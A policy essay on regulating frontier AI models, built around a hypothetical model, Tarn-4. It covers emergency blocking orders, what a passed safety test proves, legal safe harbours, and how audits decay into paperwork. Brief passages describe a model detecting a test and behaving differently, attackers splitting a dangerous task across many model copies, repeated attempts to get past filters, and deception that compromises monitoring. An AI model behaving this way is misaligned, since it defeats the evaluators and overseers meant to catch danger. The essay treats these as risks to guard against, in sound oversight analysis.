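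Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes these orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

### When a fine is large enough

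For a company that cares only about money, a fine works if:

size of the fine × chance of having to pay it > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose an emergency order keeps Tarn-4 off the market for 60 days and obeying it would cost Tarn $200 million. A fine of $10 million a day could reach $600 million if Tarn ignored the order throughout, so it would deter Tarn if Tarn thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying. The bill's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day would total only $60 million, so Tarn would be better off ignoring the order even if it were certain to get caught.

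The largest developers could afford these fines more easily. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. A $1 million daily fine is about 0.9% of that, and a $10 million one about 9%. But a fine should be compared with what the company gains from the violation. If releasing a new model early raised revenue by 5%, OpenAI would gain about $5.4 million a day before costs. A $1 million daily fine wouldn't outweigh that, but a $10 million one would if the chance of paying it were above roughly 54%.

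A flat fine can also be too heavy for smaller companies. A developer that spends heavily on AI but only just passes the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue test for the large tier earns about $46,000 a day over three years, so a $1 million fine for a single day would equal about 22 days' revenue. Europe's maximum of 3% of yearly turnover is about 11 days' revenue for any company large enough for the percentage to apply. For OpenAI, at its third-quarter revenue rate, that maximum would be about $1.2 billion, equal to 120 days of a $10 million daily fine. A percentage is fairer to companies of different sizes, and Congress could combine it with a daily fine so that the total kept rising while a violation continued.

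A developer pays a fine only if someone brings a case. The FRONTIER Act makes that more likely by letting participating state attorneys general sue over most of the developers' duties, so a developer with allies in the federal government could still be sued. Even so, raising the fine from $1 million to $100 million might not stop Tarn from releasing the model after an honest bad verdict, because doing so isn't clearly an offence.

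The fines for violating an emergency order may matter less than the other penalties. If Tarn violates an emergency order, or is about to, the Attorney General can get a court order without showing the irreparable harm that judges usually require. If Tarn's managers still didn't comply, they would be defying a judge as well as the Secretary, and would risk prison.

### What a power to block could be used for

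The US government put export controls on Anthropic's models in June after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with the company's executives, Bot Mutiny reports. The Cato Institute raised the shutdown in a discussion of free speech, noting that the administration had given no public explanation. Any law that lets officials suspend a model raises the same free speech concern, because they could use it against a model whose answers they dislike.

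The FRONTIER Act's limit on other federal action would make such episodes harder to repeat. Even the President could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order, and a developer could sue over any attempt. Officials might still use export controls for another stated reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign rival.

Political misuse can also mean leaving a dangerous model alone. If Tarn's chief executive were a major donor to the president's party, the Secretary might ignore a referral about Tarn-4. Participating state attorneys general would see the referral but couldn't issue an emergency order themselves. Congress could require the Secretary to decide on each referral within a week and give written reasons for a refusal.

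Honest officials will also make mistakes. Suppose a regulator tests 40 models, two of which are dangerous. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, on average it would fail 1.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about half of the blocked models would be safe. A second test could clear many of the safe ones if the second laboratory didn't repeat the first one's mistake, so it makes sense to keep the first block short and retest quickly.

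### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic has asked for a government power to block models, and has also challenged a government decision against itself. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk. On 26 March 2026 a federal court in California gave Anthropic a preliminary victory in its challenge to the designation, according to Faegre Drinker's *National policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments*.

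Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on 10 June Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases, and that testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons should be mandatory. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for "authority with teeth" over models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warned against overly broad powers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The export controls came two days after Amodei's essay.

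The leaked draft, last edited on 29 September, is much more protective of developers. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, whatever an evaluator had found. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

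Calvin's first objection is good, and the problem he raises is easy to fix. The draft's limits on other federal agencies are less unusual than some critics suggest, since the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But those provisions wouldn't stop Tarn-4 in the traced case, because the court could act only against an imminent risk.

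Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who defended the draft as representing the June proposals and called them "sensible policies". The two don't seem equivalent, because in June the company wanted to cover models that posed a "significant risk" of catastrophe, while the draft also required the risk to be imminent. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, after several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Anthropic also suggested that later proposals would deal with other complaints, but that isn't a promise to change the test for blocking a model.

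At the end of November, Amodei again called for stronger powers, in the plan for an agency that could block even training. The plan's speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait has an advantage over an emergency order because nobody has to prove that a disaster is close. But it would do nothing about Tarn-4's virology capabilities if Tarn planned to sell the model to the public rather than use it for research.

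Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that even these proposals don't go far enough. Lifland doubts that anyone will learn to control superintelligent AI within a year or two, and wants a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Someone who agrees will see blocking models one at a time as far too little. Other countries may not agree to slow down, in which case Lifland thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without falling behind China.

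### Court approval, time limits and appeal

Requiring a court's approval first gives the most protection against misuse, because an official has to persuade someone outside the administration before a model goes off sale. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in other emergencies, so this doesn't have to be slow. But a judge who can't defer to anyone has to personally assess the student study and the attacks on Tarn-4's filters while the model stays on sale. If Tarn's lawyers bring three experts who dispute the result, the judge may need weeks to work out which side is right.

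Time limits protect companies even when courts don't get involved. If an order expires after 45 days, the Secretary has to gather evidence or let it lapse. The limit is less useful if the Secretary can keep finding new reasons to issue another order. The FRONTIER Act forbids a second provisional order restricting the same activity unless the facts are materially different, but it doesn't limit how many times a final order can be renewed. A dangerous model can also go back on sale when an order expires because an agency was slow, so officials should be able to get an extension from a court.

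An appeal after the order has taken effect is the best arrangement for a real emergency, because Tarn-4 stays off the market during the dispute. It is a poor remedy for a company that was right, because winning in month four doesn't bring back the customers it lost in month one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering an appeal of this kind in September. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text. Their plan also included a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, which could cover inadequate safeguards without proof that harm is imminent.

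It would be better to combine the three. The Secretary could stop a model immediately for 14 days and publish the reasons, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. Keeping it off the market for longer would require approval from a judge, who would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model against the harm of leaving it on sale. For a failure like Tarn's, with weak safeguards but no imminent danger, the evaluator's verdict would delay a new release until the company had made the corrections or won an appeal. If Tarn appealed on 22 February and the court had 30 days to decide, a mistaken verdict would delay the release by at most about three and a half weeks.

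## Limiting what a passed test can be used to claim

Suppose Tarn strengthens its filters and Tarn-4 passes a second round of tests. Tarn may now release the model, but it will probably also want to use the pass to sell to hospitals and banks, and to defend itself if someone sues. Its sales staff and lawyers both have a reason to overstate what the tests covered, and few of the people they talk to will read the laboratory's report.

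### What a clean result proves

In the second round, the laboratory also gives Tarn-4 300 ordinary office tasks to see whether it will exceed its permissions, for example by opening files it has no right to read. It never does. But a model that fails occasionally could easily get the same score. If the model fails on a fraction p of such tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To state what the result rules out, statisticians usually find the p at which that chance drops to 5%:

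(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The shortcut is less accurate for small samples, where it slightly overstates the bound.

Doctors call this the rule of three. The article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it to every practising surgeon, because a run of operations without a complication doesn't show that the technique is safe.

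If customers give Tarn-4 ten million such tasks a day, a 1% failure rate means 100,000 failures a day. The laboratory would need 30 million clean trials to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, and nobody tests on that scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions every day.

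The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when people use it in later calculations. They would rather use everything already known about the risk, which is sensible but makes the answer depend on what the evaluator believed beforehand. An evaluator who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now expect about 33,000 failures a day, while another common starting assumption gives about 17,000. Tarn and its critics would probably choose different assumptions, so a report should always give the number of trials and the upper bound, and keep any best guess separate.

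The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the laboratory had only ten tasks and repeated each one thirty times. If the model reliably handles some kinds of task well and others badly, the repeats add almost no information, and passing all ten tasks is compatible with a failure rate of 26%. The tasks can also be unrepresentative, for instance if the laboratory writes clear instructions but customers write confusing ones.

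Neither assumption holds for deliberate misuse. People who want to grow a virus look for the wording most likely to work rather than choosing questions at random, try again when it fails, and tell each other what succeeded. If one wording has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting past the filters, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A clean score on 300 typical virology questions would therefore be weak evidence that the filters can stop a determined attacker.

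Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. They estimated how likely each query was to produce a dangerous answer, even if it hadn't produced one yet. They then used the pattern among the ten riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

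An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is rough, but it is much better than assuming the risk is zero. The method works only if the larger set comes from the same source as the test. The simulated attackers also didn't adapt to the model's replies. The method can help a developer predict how often a known kind of attack will succeed as use grows, but not attacks that nobody has thought of.

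### What a pass leaves out

A pass is evidence only about the dangers that were tested. If the laboratory tested only Tarn-4's help with viruses and its conduct in office tasks, the model could still be good at designing nerve agents or breaking into networks. Even the virology result could be wrong if the testers drew out too little of the model's ability, or if the model detected the test and behaved differently.

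Tarn can also change the product without altering the weights. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift", and their examples include relaxing a filter and giving the model a new tool. Suppose Tarn connects Tarn-4 to a service that orders laboratory supplies and books time on equipment. Some students in the test may have got stuck because they didn't know what to order. With the new tool, the model could handle the ordering for them, so the number of steps they completed is no longer a good guide to what someone could do with the product.

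A test result can go out of date because attackers improve, even if the product stays the same. If someone publishes a new way around the filters in May, the laboratory's report still accurately describes what its own testers managed in April, but customers would be unwise to rely on it.

Interaction among agents is harder to test, because agents may cause harm together even if each one behaves as it did in the laboratory. A user could split a dangerous procedure into twenty harmless-looking questions, give one to each of twenty copies of Tarn-4, and have another copy assemble the answers. No single question would contain enough information to prompt a refusal. Agents from different companies can also work together in combinations that no developer has tested.

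A good result for one model is also weak evidence about the company's other models. Developers usually keep several versions, including experimental ones and copies adapted for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may end up examining the most visible or best-behaved one.

### Approved products that failed

Confusion about what an approval covers has hurt people in other industries. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union. A German firm, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system and examined its design documents. TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times in about ten years, always with notice, but never inspected its business records or had the implants examined.

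PIP had been filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents, and staff hid the evidence before inspections. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

TÜV had checked whether PIP had a proper system for making the approved implant, but not whether the implants on sale were the approved ones. Patients and surgeons understandably took the mark to mean that they were. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that, under the rules of the time, certifiers had no general duty to examine devices or make unannounced visits, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. European rules now require unannounced visits.

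Boeing changed the 737 MAX while officials were still assessing it. The company had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The safety analysis it gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing hadn't sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers didn't. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

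In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 189 people. The FAA issued instructions for pilots and let other 737 MAXs keep flying. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. An agency can therefore keep an approval in force for months after its own evidence no longer supports it.

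### How a pass acquires legal force

In ordinary American negligence law, meeting an official standard is evidence that a company took reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more. A safe harbour goes further by reducing the liability of a company that has met the standard. Congress can also displace state law, which can block lawsuits under it.

Two Supreme Court decisions, a year apart, show that whether federal approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits depends heavily on the wording of the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most demanding review for devices, which took an average of 1,200 hours. Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on such devices that differed from the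 federal ones or added to them. The Court held that state negligence law imposed such requirements, and it blocked Riegel's claims. Patients could still sue if a manufacturer had broken the federal rules.

The musician Diana Levine lost her right hand and forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a judgment for her of more than $6 million, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress hadn't written a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen its warning without waiting for permission, so the company remained responsible for the warning.

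The depth of the review matters too. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a lawsuit over a pacemaker part that reached the market after a much shorter review. Such reviews took an average of 20 hours and mainly checked whether a product was equivalent to an existing one. A legislator would have a hard time justifying a law that let a four-day AI test block lawsuits.

California's SB 813 started as a safe harbour. The March 2025 version would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body designated by the state had certified its model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the defence excluded only claims of intentional misconduct. By May, the bill offered a weaker protection, a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care,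 which a victim could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The bill had changed again by 25 August 2026, about two weeks before it became law. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed it, explained in a letter to the bill's Senate sponsor that audits would be voluntary. If someone sued over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with an identified standard would only be "relevant". The group objected that the bill didn't settle who identifies the standards, and that companies might buy audits defensively. It wanted the law to make clear that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. OpenAI, a member of the group, supported the bill, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

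The trade group's worry about defensive audits is plausible, but what those audits cover seems more important. Xinhua reports that the law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could approve all of Tarn's controls without sending Tarn-4 a single question, which is close to what TÜV did at PIP. A court should give weight to such an audit only if the audit examined whatever caused the harm. The question may come up in other states, since WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists Connecticut and Virginia as already having independent verification laws.

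The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives developers no safe harbour. As introduced, it would displace state disclosure duties, but section 9 preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so an ordinary negligence claim should survive. A developer might still cite *Riegel* and argue that a verdict for failing to warn about a catastrophic risk amounts to a new state duty to disclose. Section 9 is a good answer to that argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding that the Act doesn't bar claims for injury or damage.

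### Whether passing should reduce liability

The argument for legal protection is that it gives companies a reason to accept scrutiny they could refuse. Sen. McNerney's office made this argument when the senator introduced SB 813. The bill's standards would be voluntary, and developers that met them would be eligible for certain legal protections. Without some protection, testing can increase a company's legal risk, because a victim's lawyers can use a bad result to show that the company knew about the danger.

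The California Senate Judiciary Committee made the opposite argument, that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and forces victims to absorb losses they didn't cause. Suppose Tarn-4 creates a 1% yearly chance of an accident for which Tarn would have to pay $1 billion. Tarn's expected liability is $10 million a year, so it would pay $3 million for a certificate that removed it. Now suppose a safeguard that costs $4 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. Without the safe harbour, Tarn would buy the safeguard because it would cut expected liability by $5 million a year, but with the safe harbour Tarn would have no liability left to reduce.

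The defence in the March 2025 version also applied only if the certificate was in force when the injury happened. If new evidence of danger appeared, Tarn would have had a strong reason to stop the certifier from acting on it. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself, and a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth much more to a customer than one that doesn't. Legislators were right to be careful with Fathom's argument, though this interest doesn't make it wrong.

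The case for protecting developers is much weaker when testing is compulsory, because the law no longer has to reward companies for taking part. Developers may still hide damaging documents from evaluators if victims could later obtain them, but a legal duty to provide access deals with that more directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, victims could hardly ever sue a licensed evaluator, so protecting developers as well would leave many victims with nobody to sue.

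Brundage and colleagues warn against such a gap, and against giving broad protection in return for shallow audits. They think protection is easiest to justify when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions couldn't plausibly have prevented. To benefit from a rule like that, Tarn would have to show that its precautions were good, and the pass would help only as far as the laboratory had tested them.

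### Wording a pass accurately

Tarn's advertisement might read "Tarn-4 has passed independent safety testing". An accurate version is longer:

> From 1 March to 25 April, the laboratory tested the public version of Tarn-4 with its filters on. Biology students completed an average of seven of twenty steps in a virology procedure with the model and four with a search engine, which is within the legal limit of twice the search-engine result. Six skilled attackers spent ten days trying to get past the virology filters and failed. The model stayed within its permissions in all 300 office tasks, but its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 1%. The laboratory did not test chemistry, hacking, groups of agents or versions that customers have modified. This finding expires on 25 October, or earlier if Tarn changes the weights, weakens the filters or adds tools.

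A hospital that wants to use Tarn-4 as a group of agents can see from this that the pass doesn't cover its plans. Most people won't read that much, so the law could also require a short line wherever Tarn mentions the result, such as "Tested for virology and office use only; valid until 25 October".

The FRONTIER Act requires something like the long version. Each assessment report must describe its scope, the period covered, the materials and methods, and any limits on the evaluator's work. But the developer writes the summary that most people will see. The bill expressly forbids developers from conveying a false impression in their own reports on new models, but that ban doesn't cover the summary or advertisements. Consumer law already prohibits deceptive advertising, though Tarn could reply that the model did pass.

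The US Securities and Exchange Commission reviews many companies' documents before they sell shares to the public, but securities law makes it illegal to tell investors that this review means the commission has approved the shares. An AI law could similarly ban developers from presenting a passed evaluation as a safety certificate or a government endorsement.

People also need to know how thoroughly the evaluator looked. The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 help because each comes with an account of what the evaluator could still have missed. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

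| Level | Time and cost | What a good verdict can support | What the evaluator could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests gave similar results when repeated, and its practice matched its policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
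| 3: high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring found no undisclosed major training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The second round of tests on Tarn-4 would reach only the first level. A higher level means more confidence in the verdict, even if the verdict is that a company's safeguards are terrible. Developers should therefore have to publish the level and the verdict together, or "Level 3" will soon appear in advertisements as if it were a safety grade.

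### Expiry and withdrawal

Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would check things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. They would review releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time.

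This is a good principle, but it requires defining which changes matter. If Tarn adjusts its filters every day and every adjustment cancels the finding, no finding will last a week, and Tarn may hesitate to make improvements. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new review. A fixed expiry date is cruder but avoids disputes over which changes count. A law could set a six-month limit and list a few changes that end the finding sooner.

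Findings also need to lapse when the evaluator learns that they were wrong or out of date. The FRONTIER Act requires the evaluator to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. The duty also applies if recommended corrections would no longer be adequate, or if something the developer told the government has become inaccurate. The report must explain what changed, recommend any further corrections and assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe.

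Suppose Tarn is large enough to need a licensed evaluator, and the laboratory issues a favourable report on 1 May. On 1 July it studies a new way to bypass the filters and concludes that its finding no longer holds. It must report this by 8 July. If everyone uses all the time allowed, Tarn describes its corrections on 15 July, the laboratory gives its opinion on them on 22 July, and Tarn sends both to the government on 29 July. This is fast by regulatory standards, and much faster than the FAA was with the 737 MAX.

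But the seven days begin only when the evaluator reaches its conclusion, so an evaluator that is slow to study new evidence can delay the report without missing the deadline. The public may not hear about the withdrawal, because the bill requires developers to publish the regular assessment reports but not the supplemental ones. Tarn's next regular report isn't due until 1 November, and Tarn would have until 1 December to publish it, so the latest verdict on its website could be one that the laboratory had withdrawn five months earlier.

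The licensing rules could also discourage some withdrawals. The exception that lets evaluators keep their licences when a developer ignores their advice doesn't cover deficient assessments, so an evaluator that admits a mistake in its test risks its licence. Congress could protect evaluators that promptly correct honest mistakes. It could also require developers to post a withdrawal next to the original finding within two days, without details that would help an attacker.

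## Checking whether testing has become box-ticking

A testing law can work well in its first year and achieve almost nothing by its fifth, even if developers still submit every model and every report arrives on time. The people involved may not notice, because the decline happens through small changes that each seem reasonable.

### How inspection decays

The law limits how far Tarn's models may help students through a twenty-step procedure. After two years, Tarn's engineers know roughly which steps the laboratory uses, and they train the next model to refuse questions about them. The score improves, but someone working on a slightly different virus gets as much help as before. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law.

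The laboratory has developed a template for its reports. New staff learn the job by filling it in, and a supervisor checks that no section is empty. If a model has a new ability that the template doesn't cover, nobody has been told to look for it. The staff also learn which findings Tarn accepts quietly and which lead to weeks of argument with its lawyers, and they start to word their reports to avoid those arguments. The regulator has to show Congress that the scheme is active, so it announces that all 48 reports arrived on time, which could be true even if all of them were worthless.

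Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described much of this in the 1990s in *The Audit Society*. According to LSE, Power's university, governments were moving from direct control to oversight through regulators and organisations' own internal checks, which brought in numerical measures that made organisations "auditable". Power thought this could go wrong if staff kept the audit separate from their real work, so that it changed nothing, or if they reshaped the work around whatever auditors could check. At Tarn, a compliance team might write reports that no engineer reads, or engineers might stop exploring new models freely because exploration doesn't produce a score.

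The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination but said little about how to comply. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these helped workers and others were mainly symbolic, but Edelman found that judges increasingly treated their existence as evidence of fair treatment. Something similar could happen under an AI law that requires "adequate" safeguards without defining them. If every large developer has a safety board, a regulator with no standard of its own may come to accept having one as adequate.

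### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that an audit requirement for AI can quickly become a formality. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly independent audit for bias by race and sex. They must post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study found audits from only 18 of the 391 employers and applicant notices from 13.

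The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight is exempt, but giving the score slightly more weight would bring it under the rules. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so when an audit is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its tool doesn't count. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

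Employers also had a reason not to post bad results. The law sets no limit on bias, but an unflattering audit could help someone sue under federal discrimination law. By a common rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below four-fifths. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below it, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The largest fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, which may be less than the cost of a lawsuit.

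*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published by early November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below four-fifths, so employers weren't hiding every bad result. But some audits were very poor. At least one used randomly generated scores in place of real applicants' scores. Several employers' reports contained identical results. This may be legal, because the city lets employers pool their data, but applicants can learn little about any one employer from pooled results. One auditor graded tools on whether they "passed", and the researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

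The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Even if half of those are harmless, the department missed most of the real problems. It also relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

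The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would give developers less room to declare themselves exempt, because it relies on figures for computing power, revenue and spending. But they would have more discretion over updates. A "substantial modification" to a model would require a new public report, and each large developer's safety framework would have to describe how the company decides whether a model includes one. If Tarn updates a model and publishes nothing, outsiders won't know whether it broke the law or considered the update minor. Congress could prevent this by making developers register each of these decisions with a short reason.

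### The Nimrod safety case

Local Law 144 was new, and many employers could say it didn't apply to them. But paperwork can replace inquiry even when everyone agrees that the rules apply and that lives depend on them. This happened with the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case had been completed but missed the fire hazard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how that happened.

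The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that staff at the aircraft's home base had played no part in the work, that very few of them knew the safety case existed, and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

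The Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that killed the crew. Fuel could leak onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

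A tally of completed safety cases would have recorded the Nimrod's as a success in March 2005, but counting the unresolved risks would have revealed a serious problem about 18 months before the crash.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Some were long partly to justify the consultants' invoices, and many gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Audits tended to check the process rather than whether the argument was right. A former railway inspector had already told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was actually happening.

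Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them to think. He recommended making them shorter, renaming them "risk cases" and giving frontline staff a major role in writing them. For Tarn-4, the frontline staff would be the engineers who supervise the company's AI agents every day. They probably know which controls their colleagues routinely switch off.

### Signs a regulator can measure

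A regulator can use a few simple figures to check AI testing for the same kind of decay. A bad figure can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof that testing has failed.

| Sign | What should worry a regulator | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that changed a release | Almost none do, year after year | Developers fix problems before the official test |
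| Share of serious incidents that an earlier test had flagged | Very low or very high | There were too few incidents to tell |
| Disagreement between evaluators | They almost never disagree | The models they compared were clear cases |
| Findings left uncorrected | Serious findings stay open for months | The repair requires retraining the model |
| Reports reused between models | Different models get identical results or conclusions | The evaluator kept a sound method, and the models are similar |

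To measure the first sign, the regulator needs to know what the developer planned before the test. If Tarn files its release date and planned safeguards on 1 January, the regulator can see later whether the laboratory's findings changed either. Otherwise, Tarn can say it had always meant to strengthen the filters. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues more generally that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

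The share of incidents that earlier tests had flagged is easy to misread. Suppose a group of models has 20 dangerous flaws, each of which will cause an incident unless someone fixes it, and testers find 16. If developers fix all 16, the other four cause incidents and the share is 0%. If developers fix nothing, all 20 cause incidents and the share is 80%. The testing was equally good in both cases, but the share is higher when developers ignore the results. A low share is therefore a reason to look at what the tests miss, and a high share is a reason to ask why nobody acted on the results.

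Uncorrected findings are more straightforward, as long as the regulator counts a finding as corrected only after someone has tested the fix. A developer's letter saying it has "addressed" the problem shouldn't be enough.

Disagreement is useful because evaluators who work independently on hard problems should sometimes reach different conclusions. If two laboratories agree on all 30 models they both test, they may be using the same methods or avoiding difficult questions. Constant disagreement is also worrying, since one of them may be incompetent.

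A 100% pass rate is especially ambiguous. If 40 models take the official test in a year and all pass, developers may have run the same test privately and repaired the models that failed, which would mean the law is working very well. But the test may also be too easy, the evaluators too lenient, or the models trained to pass it. The regulator can learn more by asking for the developers' earlier results. If students reached step thirteen with Tarn's first version and only step seven with the one it submitted, the test probably made the model safer. If every early version from every developer also passed, the test needs checking.

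### Estimating what nobody has found

Regulators can also estimate how many problems testers have missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. The share of marked fish in the second group roughly equals the share of the whole population they caught the first time.

Two independent teams can do the same with Tarn-4. The first finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, including four that the first had also found. The first team therefore found 40% of the second team's problems. If it found 40% of all the problems in the model, its 12 imply a total of 30:

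estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together, the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different problems, so about 12 remain.

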